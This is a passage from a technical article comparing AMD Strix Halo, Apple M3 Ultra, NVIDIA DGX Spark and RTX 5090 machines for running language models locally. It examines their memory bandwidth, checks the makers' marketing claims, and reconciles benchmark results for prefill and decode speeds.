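| Bandwidth | 256 GB/s | 819 GB/s | 273 GB/s | 1,792 GB/s |
| Graphics processor | 40 compute units | 60 or 80 cores | 6,144 cores | 21,760 cores |
| Power | 45 to 120 W for the chip | up to 480 W for the computer | 140 W for the chip, 240 W power supply | 575 W for the card |
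| Launch price | $1,999 with 128 GB (Framework Desktop, without storage) | $3,999 with 96 GB, $9,499 with 512 GB | $3,999 | $1,999 for the card alone |
| Price per GB of memory | $16 | $42 with 96 GB, $19 with 512 GB | $31 | $62 |
| Ceiling for a dense model that fills the memory | 2 tokens/s | 1.6 tokens/s with 512 GB | 2.1 tokens/s | 56 tokens/s |

Graphics unit counts aren't comparable across makers. One AMD compute unit contains 64 of the small arithmetic units that NVIDIA calls cores, and one Apple core contains more than 64.

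### The RTX 5090 and its 32 GB

NVIDIA announced the RTX 5090 in January 2025 and began selling it at the end of the month. Its GDDR7 memory chips make the card fast but limit how much memory it has. The card has 16 of these chips, each holding 2 GB. Each chip has a 32-bit connection to the processor that carries 28 billion bits a second per wire, for 112 GB/s per chip.

The shared-memory machines use LPDDR5 or LPDDR5X, low-power memory made for phones and thin laptops. In a Strix Halo PC, one package holds 16 GB, eight times as much as a GDDR7 chip. Its connection is 32 bits wide, like the GDDR7 chip's, but each wire carries only 8 billion bits a second, so the package delivers 32 GB/s, less than a third of the GDDR7 chip's speed. A maker can fit more GDDR7 by using denser chips and putting them on both sides of the circuit board. NVIDIA did this on the RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card that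 has 96 GB and costs several times as much as an RTX 5090.

A model that fits in 32 GB runs far faster on the RTX 5090 than on any of the other three. The 40 GB dense model has to be split between the card and the CPU, but its ceiling is still 8 or 9 tokens a second, against 6 or 7 on a Strix Halo PC or a DGX Spark. By the same arithmetic, the two shared-memory machines are faster only for models larger than about 45 GB. In practice the crossover probably comes at a smaller size, given the larger losses that Javat and Kazakov measured.

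### AMD's wider memory bus

A memory bus is the set of wires between a processor and its memory, and its width is the number of bits it can move at once. Most laptop chips have a 128-bit bus. AMD doubled the width to 256 bits for Strix Halo, which can move 32 bytes 8 billion times a second, or 256 GB/s.

AMD doubled the width of the memory bus to support a larger graphics processor. Ben Conrad, a product director at AMD, told Subramaniam (2025) in *Our big Middle cores are better than their army of little cores* that a much bigger graphics processor without more bandwidth would have been "extremely constrained". AMD's next-largest laptop chip has 16 compute units on a 128-bit bus, so even with the doubled bus, each of Strix Halo's 40 units gets slightly less bandwidth than a unit in that chip.

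Conrad also described the bandwidth as identical to that of NVIDIA's RTX 4070. This is true of the laptop version, which was the competitor AMD had in mind, but the desktop version has about twice as much. Strix Halo's graphics processor also shares its 256 GB/s with the CPU, whereas a graphics card has dedicated memory.

To make up some of the difference, AMD added a 32 MB cache between the graphics processor and memory. In Cozma's (2025) interview, *AMD's Strix Halo*, a senior AMD engineer conceded that the chip's memory was "undersized" next to a graphics card's and put the gain from the cache at double-digit percentages in some cases. Games benefit because they often reread the same data. Text generation gains very little because the processor reads tens of gigabytes of other weights before it reuses a given weight, and by then the cache has replaced it.

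The wide bus also meant that buyers couldn't add memory later. In *Introducing the Framework Desktop*, Patel (2025) explained that his company, the PC maker Framework, spent months with AMD looking for a way to use replaceable modules. They found none that worked at that speed and width, so Framework soldered the memory to the board. AMD could have put the memory inside the processor's package, but Conrad said that twice the usual number of memory chips would have made the package huge, and that PC makers like to choose and buy their own memory. Strix Halo also doesn't support a discrete graphics card, so an owner can't add an RTX 5090 later to run models that would fit on it.

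AMD sells chips, not computers, so the price depended on the PC maker. Framework's small desktop started at $1,099 with 32 GB and a lesser chip in the same family. The 128 GB version with the top chip cost $1,999 without storage or an operating system. By July 2026, that version's price had reached $3,449, according to Notebookcheck. In Windows, the graphics processor can use up to 96 GB of the 128 GB, which is enough for gpt-oss-120b. TechPowerUp (2025) reported that Framework had seen higher limits on Linux.

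### What AMD claimed for Strix Halo

AMD presented Strix Halo as "the power of a workstation in a thin and light laptop". The first machines to use the chip were an ASUS gaming tablet, an HP laptop and a small HP desktop. The launch release mentioned "incredibly large AI models" only in passing, alongside gaming, rendering and engineering software.

In its slides for the CES trade show, AMD (2025) called Strix Halo "the world's first AI PC processor to run 70B LLM", meaning a language model with 70 billion parameters. The claim holds only because an endnote defines a next-generation AI PC as one whose NPU reaches at least 40 TOPS, which excludes Macs that could already run such a model. Apple had been selling a Mac with 192 GB of memory, easily enough for a 70B model, since 2023, but even its M4 chips miss the threshold by 2 TOPS.

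AMD also advertised up to 2.2 times the speed of an RTX 4090, NVIDIA's previous top gaming card, on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The model needs about 40 GB of memory at the 4-bit setting AMD chose, but the card has only 24 GB. AMD listed the card with "40GB GPU memory", which probably includes the 16 GB of system memory that Windows lets a card use on a PC with 32 GB.

The RTX 4090's disadvantage depends on how the PC handles the roughly 18 GB of the model that doesn't fit on the card. If the CPU computes that part, Strix Halo's ceiling is about 1.3 times the RTX 4090's. If the card has to fetch it over its 32 GB/s link for every token, the ratio is nearly 4. AMD's figure falls between the two, so it is believable for this model. The RTX 4090 would be faster on a model that fits in 24 GB, because it reads its own memory about four times as fast as Strix Halo does. The test barely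 measured prefill because the prompt was only 100 tokens long.

A later AMD comparison has the same weakness. AMD reported generating images 3.9 times as fast as a MacBook Pro with 48 GB of memory, and gave memory capacity as one of the reasons. But Apple was already selling MacBook Pros with 128 GB, on a chip with about twice the memory bandwidth of Strix Halo.

Framework promised that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model at 6 bits would run "at real-time conversational speed". The chip has to read 58 GB from memory for each token, so its bandwidth of 256 GB/s allows at most 4.4 tokens a second. That is slightly slower than most people read, so the promise is optimistic even if the chip reaches its full bandwidth.

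Strix Halo gave AMD an ordinary x86 PC that could hold a large model and run Windows, most versions of Linux and existing PC software. AMD didn't offer it as a way to develop for its Instinct datacentre accelerators, which appeared on a separate CES slide with no link to the laptop chip. This is probably partly because AMD's PC graphics and datacentre chips use different designs, RDNA and CDNA, so a developer who tunes a program on a Strix Halo PC would have to tune it again for an Instinct chip. Conrad described unifying the two designs as a long-term project.

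### Apple's two joined chips

Apple had used wide memory buses in its more expensive Macs since 2021. AppleInsider reported that AMD vice-president Joe Macri acknowledged at the launch of Strix Halo that the success of those Macs had made it easier for AMD to build the chip.

Apple makes the M3 Ultra by joining two M3 Max chips in one package. Each chip has a 512-bit memory bus, so the pair has 1,024 bits, four times the width of AMD's bus. Apple's bandwidth advantage comes entirely from this width, because its memory is slower per wire. Its 819 GB/s over 1,024 bits works out to 6.4 billion transfers a second, against AMD's 8 billion.

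When two chips share memory, each would normally read its own half faster than the other half. Apple (2025) linked two chips with more than 10,000 connections that carry over 2,500 GB/s, about three times the memory's bandwidth. The link therefore shouldn't slow access to either half, and software can treat the pair as one chip.

A wide bus takes up silicon and requires many memory packages, which makes the chip expensive. AMD had to interest PC makers that wanted to choose their own memory and meet their own price targets. Apple designs the whole computer, mounts the memory in the processor's package and sets the price itself, so it could more easily justify such a chip for a small number of buyers.

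Those buyers paid a lot for the large configurations. The M3 Ultra Mac Studio started at $3,999 with 96 GB. The 512 GB configuration also required the version with 80 graphics cores. MacRumors (2025) listed the upgrades at $1,500 for the chip and $4,000 for the memory, bringing the total to $9,499. No rival offered as much graphics-accessible memory for the price, and it cost less per gigabyte than a DGX Spark. The 96 GB model was poor value per gigabyte, although it has the same 819 GB/s memory bandwidth, according to Apple's specification sheet, *Mac Studio (2025)*.

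The M3 Ultra's weak point was arithmetic, because its graphics cores lacked the matrix-multiplication units that Apple added with the M5 generation. This left it less well equipped for processing long prompts than for generating answers.

### What Apple claimed for the Mac Studio

Apple marketed the Mac Studio mostly to people who edit video, images and music. One of the eight speed comparisons in Apple's (2025) launch announcement involved a language model, and most of the others measured creative software such as Photoshop, Final Cut Pro and the 3D renderer Redshift. The announcement also promoted the computer for AI, claiming that it could run models with "over 600 billion parameters entirely in memory".

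The specifications support this if the model is stored at reduced precision, a condition Apple didn't mention. A 671-billion-parameter model such as DeepSeek R1 takes up 671 GB at 8 bits per parameter, which is too much for the machine's memory. At 4.25 bits it takes about 360 GB, which leaves room for a long conversation. The model also has to be a mixture of experts to run at a practical speed. The M3 Ultra has to read about 20 GB per token for DeepSeek R1, which limits it to about 40 tokens a second. A dense model of the same size would be limited to 2.3 tokens a second.

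The one language-model comparison was more misleading. Apple advertised token generation up to 16.9 times as fast as on the M1 Ultra, on a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. A faster chip can't explain that gap, because the M1 Ultra reads memory at 800 GB/s, almost as fast as the M3 Ultra. But the M1 Ultra has at most 128 GB of memory, too little to hold a model of that size, so the older Mac must have spent most of its time fetching weights from storage. Apple did credit the gain to "massive amounts of unified memory", but a reader could easily assume the speedup applies to smaller models too.

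Apple compared the Mac Studio with workstation graphics cards rather than datacentre accelerators, and correctly said that its 512 GB of memory far exceeded that of any such card. The RTX PRO 6000, which NVIDIA announced two weeks later, has less than a fifth of that memory but more than twice the Mac Studio's bandwidth. Apple's own assistant features still sent larger requests to its datacentres. Reviewers, rather than Apple, made local AI the main story, as in ServeTheHome's *New 512GB Unified Memory Apple Mac Studio is the Local AI Play*. In August 2026, Apple (2026) announced an M5 Ultra model with the same 512 GB maximum, and by then it was explicitly advertising the machine to AI researchers.

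### NVIDIA's Arm processor and Linux

NVIDIA already had the graphics processor it wanted, a version of the Blackwell design used in its datacentre chips and RTX 50 gaming cards, but it needed a CPU to go with it in one package. Choosing an Arm CPU meant NVIDIA didn't have to rely on Intel or AMD, rivals that make nearly all x86 processors. It also let developers use the same programs on a desktop and in a datacentre, where NVIDIA's systems paired Blackwell chips with its own Arm CPU, Grace.

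NVIDIA designed the resulting chip, the GB10, with MediaTek, a Taiwanese company best known for phone processors. NVIDIA calls the CPU part Grace, like its datacentre CPU, but the name is misleading. The GB10 has 20 standard Arm cores of the kind found in phones and laptops, as Tom's Hardware points out, whereas the datacentre Grace uses Arm's server cores. Both run the same Arm instructions, but programs that depend heavily on the CPU will perform differently.

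The DGX Spark's CPU and graphics processor communicate over a link based on the one in NVIDIA's datacentre chips. NVIDIA (2025) advertised it as having five times the bandwidth of fifth-generation PCIe, the connection a graphics card uses. The link is fast enough not to slow reads from memory, which supplies only 273 GB/s. The memory's speed is still about four times the 64 GB/s at which a graphics card reaches the PC's memory when it has run out of its own.

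The DGX Spark's memory bus is the same width as AMD's, and its slightly higher bandwidth comes from faster LPDDR5X. NVIDIA's machine has much more arithmetic and networking capacity than AMD's. It includes a datacentre network adapter that runs at up to 200 gigabits a second, so owners can connect two machines and split a model between them.

The DGX Spark comes with DGX OS, NVIDIA's version of Ubuntu Linux, and NVIDIA's AI software already installed, and it doesn't run Windows. This setup suited developers who would later run their programs on NVIDIA's Linux servers, but it made the machine a worse general-purpose PC. *DGX Spark vs. Strix Halo*, a forum post by a developer who used both machines, reports that Fedora, another version of Linux, started only in a basic graphics mode on the DGX Spark because its drivers didn't recognise the chip, but ran without trouble on the AMD machine.

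### What NVIDIA claimed for the DGX Spark

NVIDIA announced the DGX Spark on 6 January 2025 under the name Project DIGITS, with sales planned for May at a starting price of $3,000 (NVIDIA, 2025). It began taking orders on 15 October, five months late according to heise online's *Mini-PCs*, at a price of $3,999 (TechIntelPro, 2025). Some of the increase may reflect storage, since the January price was for a machine with "up to" 4 TB and the October model had the full 4 TB.

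Of the three makers, only NVIDIA sold its machine as a small version of a datacentre system. It called the DGX Spark "the world's smallest AI supercomputer" and promised its "AI stack in a compact desktop form factor" in the October launch release (NVIDIA, 2025). Developers were meant to build and test a model at their desks, then move it to NVIDIA's cloud service or another datacentre "with virtually no code changes".

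Calling the DGX Spark a "supercomputer" is hard to justify. Its petaflop figure is for 4-bit arithmetic with half the weights set to zero, while the usual ranking of supercomputers measures 64-bit arithmetic.

The promise about code is more solid, because the DGX Spark and the datacentre chips use the same graphics design and the same CUDA software. But the same program may run well on only one of them. NVIDIA rates a datacentre Blackwell chip at up to 20 petaflops in the same 4-bit format, 20 times the DGX Spark's figure, and the datacentre chip's memory is 29 times as fast, so the DGX Spark has less bandwidth for each unit of arithmetic. A developer can use the DGX Spark to check that a program works and gives the right answers, but would have to choose batch sizes and other speed settings again on the larger hardware.

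NVIDIA also claimed that one DGX Spark could run models of up to 200 billion parameters, and two linked machines up to 405 billion. At 4 bits per parameter, these models need 100 GB and about 203 GB, so both fit, though the smaller one leaves little room to spare on a single machine. This is consistent with NVIDIA's later tests, in which a 235-billion-parameter model used more than 120 GB and the company ran it on two machines. A dense 200-billion-parameter model would run slowly, however, writing at most 2.7 tokens a second on one DGX Spark.

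In a post for developers, NVIDIA described the machine as "an alternative to cloud instances and data-center queues", a stronger claim than saying developers could use it to prepare work for the cloud. As evidence, it listed three fine-tuning jobs, in which a developer trains an existing model further on new data. It said none of them could run on a consumer card with 32 GB of memory, the amount on its own RTX 5090.

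The statement is certainly true of the largest job, on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, whose weights alone take up 35 GB at 4 bits. It is less convincing for the job on an 8-billion-parameter model, whose weights take up 16 GB at 16 bits. For that job NVIDIA used LoRA, which leaves those weights fixed and trains only a small set of added ones. NVIDIA processed four long text samples at a time, and a developer with an RTX 5090 could save memory by processing fewer.

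## How the 2025 machines performed in tests

Independent test results for the DGX Spark appeared in mid-October 2025, as NVIDIA began taking orders. They mostly showed that the machine can run models too large for any gaming card but generates text slowly, as expected from its memory bandwidth. Speeds varied widely because the software was new. Within days, testers had reported from 12 to 53 tokens a second for the same model on the same machine.

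### The DGX Spark against graphics cards

One of the first detailed tests was *NVIDIA DGX Spark In-Depth Review* by LMSYS, which develops SGLang, a program for serving models. NVIDIA gave LMSYS early access to the machine. The table shows the review's results for gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two open-weight models, running in Ollama with one request at a time.

| Machine | Prefill (tokens/s) | Decode (tokens/s) |
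|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA DGX Spark | 2,053 | 49.7 |
| NVIDIA RTX 5090 | 8,519 | 205 |
| NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 | 10,108 | 215 |

The RTX 5090 was about four times as fast as the DGX Spark in both phases, although its memory is 6.6 times as fast. By the same byte count used for gpt-oss-120b, the smaller model reads about 3.7 GB per token, so memory speed limits the DGX Spark to 74 tokens a second and the RTX 5090 to about 480. The DGX Spark reached two-thirds of its limit, while the RTX 5090, at 205 tokens a second, reached less than half. The RTX 5090 takes 4.9 milliseconds per token but needs only 2 milliseconds to read the weights. The rest probably goes on starting many small operations, which faster memory doesn't speed up.

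The DGX Spark's figure later changed in the results sheet linked from the review. Cem Dilmegani, an analyst at the research firm AIMultiple, noticed that the sheet gives 60.9 tokens a second, while the review still has 49.7. Dilmegani's *DGX Spark alternatives*, updated in September 2026, reports that the sheet gives no test dates, prompt lengths or software versions for these runs. The sheet also lists a Mac Studio with Apple's M1 Max, a 2022 machine, at 52.7. The DGX Spark is slightly slower than this three-year-old Mac on this model by the review's figure, but 16% faster by the sheet's.

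Large dense models were slow, as expected. LMSYS got 2.7 tokens a second from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 at 8 bits, against a ceiling of 3.9. Ollama's *NVIDIA DGX Spark performance* (2025), the software maker's own test, reports 4.4 tokens a second for the 4-bit version, against a ceiling of 7. Both speeds are about two-thirds of the ceiling, a reasonable rule of thumb for dense models on this machine.

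The DGX Spark did better with many requests at once. Using SGLang and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, LMSYS measured a total output of 20.5 tokens a second with one request and 368 with 32. That is an 18-fold gain, short of the linear scaling LMSYS described, and each request slowed to 11.5 tokens a second.

Mixture-of-experts models gain less from batching than dense models do. In JetsonHacks' *llama.cpp on NVIDIA DGX Spark* (2025), a copy of the llama.cpp project's results, going from one request to 32 multiplied total output speed by 13 for a dense 7-billion-parameter model but only by 5 for gpt-oss-120b, a mixture-of-experts model. Ollama gained almost nothing in one owner's test. *Measured inference benchmarks on a single DGX Spark* reports a total of 42.5 tokens a second for eight simultaneous requests, against 42.1 for one.

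### The DGX Spark against Strix Halo

AMD's Strix Halo is the DGX Spark's closest rival, with the same amount of memory and 6% less memory bandwidth. In a widely repeated comparison on gpt-oss-120b, the DGX Spark processed 1,723 tokens a second in prefill and 38.55 in decode, while Strix Halo processed only 340 in prefill. *DGX Spark vs Mac Studio & Halo* (Dilmegani, 2025) reproduced these figures and credited them to the website Hardware-Corner.net. The DGX Spark results there came from Georgi Gerganov, the creator of llama.cpp.

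Gerganov's decode figure rose 37%, to 52.9 tokens a second, after a code change. The change log in JetsonHacks' copy dates the first results to 14 October and the code change to 15 October. Dilmegani's article still gave the old figure in December, and its September 2026 version dropped the whole comparison.

*DGX Spark vs AMD Strix Halo*, a post on NVIDIA's forum by the developer who tried Fedora on both machines, gives a better comparison. The developer ran the same llama.cpp test on each, with up to 32,768 tokens already in the conversation. On the AMD machine, llama.cpp can use the graphics processor through either ROCm, AMD's own AI software, or Vulkan, a graphics interface that most makers support. Each cell gives prefill speed and then decode speed in tokens per second.

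| Tokens already in the conversation | DGX Spark | Strix Halo, ROCm | Strix Halo, Vulkan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,939 / 56.3 | 1,001 / 47.5 | 527 / 52.6 |
| 8,192 | 1,738 / 48.6 | 702 / 42.4 | 356 / 45.9 |
| 32,768 | 1,242 / 39.1 | 344 / 35.3 | 139 / 36.2 |

When the other machine runs Vulkan, the DGX Spark decodes 7 to 8% faster at the start and end of the range, almost exactly matching its lead in bandwidth. Its prefill lead is much larger and grows with the conversation, from 1.9-fold to 3.6-fold against ROCm and from 3.7-fold to 9-fold against Vulkan. Prefill slows on both machines because the model has to relate each new token to all the earlier ones.

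Part of Strix Halo's slowdown is a software problem. A ROCm build with AMD's rocWMMA library, which some users recommend, processed prompts at 1,031 tokens a second at the start but only 228 at the end, while its decode speed fell from 47.8 tokens a second to 18.1. The better ROCm figures in the table come from a build without the library. The widely repeated figure of 340 tokens a second for an empty conversation is lower than any the developer measured, so the fivefold gap it implied overstated the difference between the chips.

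Tom's Hardware compared the DGX Spark with a Corsair mini-PC built on the same AMD chip and got a similar result. The DGX Spark led in prefill and usually in decode, and the two were closest on Gemma 3 27B, a dense model that puts heavy demands on both machines' memory. Image generation, which needs a lot of arithmetic, took just over a minute on the DGX Spark and four times as long on the AMD machine.

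In a comparison published in May 2026, AMD reported that its Strix Halo had 4 to 14% higher throughput than the DGX Spark on four models, and 7% higher on gpt-oss-120b. The test used only 100 tokens of context, which hides the difference in prefill speed. As Dilmegani notes, AMD gave no absolute speeds and too little detail on formats and software to repeat the test. Better software could give AMD a small lead in decode, since the two machines' memory speeds are so close, but that lead would matter little with long prompts.

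In October 2025 the forum developer recommended Strix Halo as a power-efficient machine for models such as gpt-oss. Three months later the developer preferred the DGX Spark unless money was a concern, partly because Strix Halo machines had become more expensive.

### Why the same machine gave 12 tokens a second, or 41, or 61

The results sheet that LMSYS published with its review first listed gpt-oss-120b on the DGX Spark at 95 tokens a second for prefill and 11.7 for decode. Ollama then tested the same model with a newer version of the same program and release-day firmware, and got 1,169 for prefill and 41.1 for decode. It repeated the test ten times on a passage from *A Tale of Two Cities*, with caching off. *Optimizing GPT-OSS on NVIDIA DGX Spark* (Zhou, 2025), posted on LMSYS's site in November, reported about 50 tokens a second in SGLang.

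| Date | Software | Prefill (tokens/s) | Decode (tokens/s) | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-October 2025 | Ollama | 95 | 11.7 | LMSYS |
| 14 October 2025 | llama.cpp | 1,723 | 38.6 | Gerganov |
| 15 October 2025 | llama.cpp, improved | 1,689 | 52.9 | Gerganov |
| 23 October 2025 | Ollama 0.12.6 | 1,169 | 41.1 | Ollama |
| 3 November 2025 | SGLang | not given | about 50 | Zhou |
| February 2026 | llama.cpp | 2,444 | 58.7 | llama.cpp project |
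| August 2026 | Ollama | not given | 42.1 | owner on NVIDIA's forum |
| August 2026 | vLLM | not given | 60.7 | same owner |

The first result must have been a fault, since the memory allows 55 tokens a second even for OpenAI's original file. The newer version of Ollama was 12 times as fast in prefill and 3.5 times as fast in decode. That would fit an early version running part of the model on the CPU, but this is a guess.

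Different model files explain much of the remaining spread. Ollama keeps the attention and output layers at 16 bits, as in OpenAI's original. According to Ollama, some files labeled as OpenAI's 4-bit format store the attention layers in 8 bits instead. The file in the llama.cpp tests is 63.4 GB, against about 65 GB for OpenAI's, which is the difference that change would produce. If the output layer is also at 8 bits, each token requires reading about 3.5 GB from memory instead of 5. At the 200 to 213 GB/s that owners measured, this allows 57 to 61 tokens a second, close to llama.cpp's 58.7. The difference in files also explains why Ollama stayed at 41 or 42 tokens a second from October 2025 to August 2026 while llama.cpp got faster. None of these tests checked whether the smaller file gives worse answers.

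vLLM had the opposite problem at first. A developer who profiled it, in the forum thread *vLLM on GB10*, found that it converted the output layer, which scores every possible next token, to 32 bits. The layer has about 0.58 billion parameters, so it would take up 2.3 GB at 32 bits instead of 1.2. If the chip reads all of that for each token, the limit falls from 40 to 43 tokens a second to about 33 to 35.

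Settings also affect the results. The developer with both machines first got 44.7 tokens a second on the DGX Spark, less than on the AMD machine. Gerganov suggested turning off memory mapping, which loads a model by having the operating system read the file as needed. With it off, decode speed rose to 56.3 tokens a second. The setting made no difference on Strix Halo, so a tester who left memory mapping on would have concluded that AMD's machine was faster.

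Even two benchmarks from the same program can disagree. In JetsonHacks' copy of the llama.cpp results, the DGX Spark generated 51.0 tokens a second after 4,096 tokens of context in one test and 42.6 after a prompt of the same length in another. Each test generated only 32 tokens. Ollama's own table lists a prefill speed of 1,911 tokens a second for a 70-billion-parameter model. That is hard to believe, because a 32-billion-parameter model reached only 705 and the larger model needs more than twice the arithmetic for each token.

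Some speed comparisons are misleading because the machines are running different models. In the forum thread *DGX Spark performance*, a user asked how to speed up a DGX Spark that generated 9.5 tokens a second when another generated 43.7. The slower machine was running a dense 32-billion-parameter model, while the faster one was running gpt-oss-20b, which uses 3.6 billion parameters for each token.

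### RTX 5090 against M3 Ultra

In May 2026, Javat and Kazakov published the most systematic comparison of NVIDIA cards and Macs. They ran small models on the cards with TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's inference software, and used MLX, Apple's machine-learning framework, on the Macs. For models that didn't fit on a card, they used llama.cpp. Each run generated 256 tokens, and they averaged three runs after two warm-ups.

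On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the RTX 5090 generated 265 tokens a second and the M3 Ultra 155. The card was 71% faster, although it has 2.2 times the memory bandwidth. Generating each token requires reading about 3 GB of 16-bit weights, which limits the card to roughly 600 tokens a second, and it reached less than half of that. Results on a model this small are a poor guide to performance on the models people would buy these machines to run. On a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, the card's lead grew to 2.8-fold, at 151 tokens a second against 55, even though it ran a 6-bit copy and the Mac a smaller 4-bit one.

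The card's results also depended on NVIDIA's software. With an 8-billion-parameter model in NVIDIA's 4-bit format, the newer of two engines inside TensorRT-LLM generated 151 tokens a second. The older one generated 93, no faster than a 16-bit copy of the model in llama.cpp. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the older RTX 4090 produced its first token in 8 milliseconds, while the RTX 5090 took 18. Javat and Kazakov attribute the RTX 5090's slower start to immature software, which is plausible because the newer card is better equipped for prefill.

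Their most quoted result concerns a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that doesn't fit on the card.

| Machine | Format | Share on the CPU | Decode (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | about 3 bits | none | 46.5 |
| RTX 5090 | about 4 bits | 25% | 2.3 |
| M3 Ultra | 4 bits | none | 13.1 |
| M4 Pro | 4 bits | none | 5.1 |

Speed fell 95%, from 46.5 to 2.3 tokens a second. The faster run used a smaller copy of the model, but that explains little of the drop. If a card with enough memory ran the 4-bit copy at the same fraction of its maximum speed, it would generate about 30 tokens a second, and 2.3 is still more than 90% below that.

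The slow run looks slower than it had to be. An RTX 5090 with a quarter of the model in ordinary system memory should reach up to 8 or 9 tokens a second. At 2.3 tokens a second, the CPU was reading its share of the model at only about 25 GB/s, a quarter of what two modules of DDR5 supply. Javat and Kazakov don't describe the PC's processor or system memory, so it is unclear whether the hardware or the software was responsible.

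Their mixture-of-experts result is more doubtful. In their table, an 80-billion-parameter model with 3 billion active parameters wrote 4.7 tokens a second with 28% of the model on the CPU, but their text gives 8.1. The blogger's PC in *NVIDIA DGX Spark vs Mac Studio vs RTX-4080* was faster on a larger model, even though it had a weaker card and did most of the work on the CPU. A better split would leave only the experts in system memory and keep the parts that every token uses on the card. For gpt-oss-120b, the CPU would then read 1.9 GB per token, which takes 19 milliseconds at 100 GB/s, and the ceiling would be about 48 tokens a second. So the loss of over 90% is a fair warning for dense models but not for mixture-of-experts models.

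Among the Macs, the dense model ran 2.6 times as fast on the M3 Ultra as on the M4 Pro, close to the threefold difference in bandwidth. The 80-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model ran faster on the M4 Pro, at 52.3 tokens a second compared with 49.1 on the M3 Ultra. Javat and Kazakov suggest that the link between the M3 Ultra's two chips adds delays, or that the newer M4 cores handle the routing faster, but they tested neither idea. The model reads only about 1.7 GB per token, so both machines ran far below the speeds their bandwidth allowed, and something else limited them.

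### The claim of 23 times the energy efficiency

Javat and Kazakov also report that the M3 Ultra produced up to 23 times as many tokens per joule as the RTX 5090. Tokens per joule is speed divided by power, and the card was 1.71 times as fast, so a 23-fold advantage means that the card drew 23 × 1.71, or about 39 times, the power of the Mac's chip. If the card drew its full 575 watts, the M3 Ultra drew about 15 watts. The card probably drew less on such a small model, in which case the M3 Ultra did too.

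That figure is implausibly low for the whole machine. Generating 155 tokens a second with 16-bit weights means reading about 465 GB/s from memory. At roughly 4 picojoules a bit, which is typical for this type of memory, the reads would use about 15 watts, not counting the graphics processor's arithmetic. The paper lists the 16-bit format only for the NVIDIA tests, so the Mac may have used a smaller format, which would require reading less data.

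The two power readings also cover different hardware. On the PC, the researchers polled NVIDIA's energy counter for the whole card, including its memory. On the Mac, they sampled the SoC's power with Apple's powermetrics tool. Neither reading covers a complete computer, so a meter at the wall socket would have been fairer to both. The runs were also short, and because the card took about one second for 256 tokens, sampling every 100 milliseconds gave only about ten samples.

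The paper leaves out the energy plots "for brevity" and gives no figures in watts or joules, so readers can't check how the 23 was calculated. Apple probably still has an advantage, because the M3 Ultra's memory and processor run at lower speeds and use less power for the same work. If the Mac drew 100 watts and the card 575, the advantage would be 3.4-fold.

### Apple's chips and the cost of reading a prompt

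The longest prompt in that comparison had 496 tokens, about a page of text, so the results showed almost nothing about prefill, the weak point of Apple's chips before the M5. Benazir and Lin tested prefill more thoroughly in August 2025. They ran Llama models in llama.cpp on an M2 Ultra, an M2 Max, an M4 Pro, and one or two 48 GB NVIDIA RTX A6000 workstation cards.

The M2 Ultra and the A6000 have nearly equal memory speeds, 800 and 768 GB/s, so they are useful for comparing prompt processing with text generation. On the 4-bit 70-billion-parameter model, the A6000 generated 15.5 tokens a second and the M2 Ultra 13.4. With a 2,048-token prompt, the A6000 processed 431 tokens a second and the M2 Ultra 122. The A6000 is an older design, so the RTX 5090 would have a larger lead over the M2 Ultra in both phases on any model that fits in its 32 GB.

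The Mac was faster when the model was too large for one graphics card's memory. An 8-bit copy of the same model ran at 8.8 tokens a second on the M2 Ultra, against 2.4 on a single A6000, which had to run part of it on the CPU. Adding a second A6000 provided enough memory for the 8-bit copy but didn't speed up the 4-bit one, which ran at 15.4 tokens a second on two cards. When a model serving one user is split by layers, the cards work one after another, so their bandwidths don't add up.

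A model can also fit in memory but run too slowly to be useful. The M2 Ultra, with 192 GB, was the only machine in the study that could load the 405-billion-parameter Llama, and it took 1.6 seconds per token to run a 2-bit version.

The study also shows why a smaller file can be slower on Apple's chips. Common formats in llama.cpp store each small block of weights with a scale and an offset, which take little computation to undo. Other formats store an index into a table of preset patterns, which saves space but makes the processor look up each pattern. On the M2 Ultra, a table-based format of 2.6 bits per weight was nearly as slow as an ordinary one of 6.6 bits. The extra work appears in the chip's counters, which showed the arithmetic units only 36% busy during decode with the smallest table-based format.

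NVIDIA's cards didn't have this problem and got faster as the files shrank. Comparing a Mac and an NVIDIA card on the same table-based file therefore makes the Mac look worse than it is.

Prefill on the M2 Ultra was fastest at 16 bits, at 154 tokens a second against 122 for the 4-bit copy, because the chip handles 16-bit numbers directly. But decode was nearly three times as fast with the 4-bit copy as at 16 bits.

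### What long prompts do to the ranking

Personal agents, programs that use a model to carry out multi-step tasks, send much longer prompts than these tests used. A request can include instructions, tool descriptions, several files and the results of earlier steps, and the answer may be a short command. The forum developer's measurements can be used to estimate how long gpt-oss-120b takes to read a 32,768-token prompt, by adding up the time for each stretch of the prompt at the speed measured for that depth.

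| Machine | 500-token prompt, 500-token answer | Reading a 32,768-token prompt | Writing 500 tokens after it | Total for the long prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGX Spark | 9 s | 21 s | 13 s | 34 s |
| Strix Halo, ROCm | 11 s | 64 s | 14 s | 78 s |
| Strix Halo, Vulkan | 10 s | 148 s | 14 s | 162 s |

For a short question, the DGX Spark and Strix Halo take almost the same time, whether Strix Halo uses ROCm or Vulkan, though Vulkan is the better choice. With the long prompt, the DGX Spark is fastest. Strix Halo takes more than twice as long with ROCm and almost five times as long with Vulkan. The buyer of a $2,000 Strix Halo machine would notice little difference in a chat but would wait much longer when running an agent.

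The gap narrows if the program keeps the KV cache from the previous step, because the model then processes only the new text. For 2,000 new tokens and a 500-token answer, the total time is 14 seconds on the DGX Spark, 20 with ROCm and 28 with Vulkan. If an early line of the prompt changes, the model must process everything after it again.

One owner disputes that prefill matters on the DGX Spark. *Measured inference benchmarks on a single DGX Spark* reports that the machine read a 27,000-token prompt in 3.6 seconds and calls context "nearly free". That is 7,500 tokens a second, more than the 6,000 the post gives as the machine's steady rate, so part of the prompt may already have been in the cache. The post doesn't name the model, but gpt-oss-120b would take at least 11 seconds to read the same prompt, even at the 2,444 tokens a second that llama.cpp reached in February 2026.

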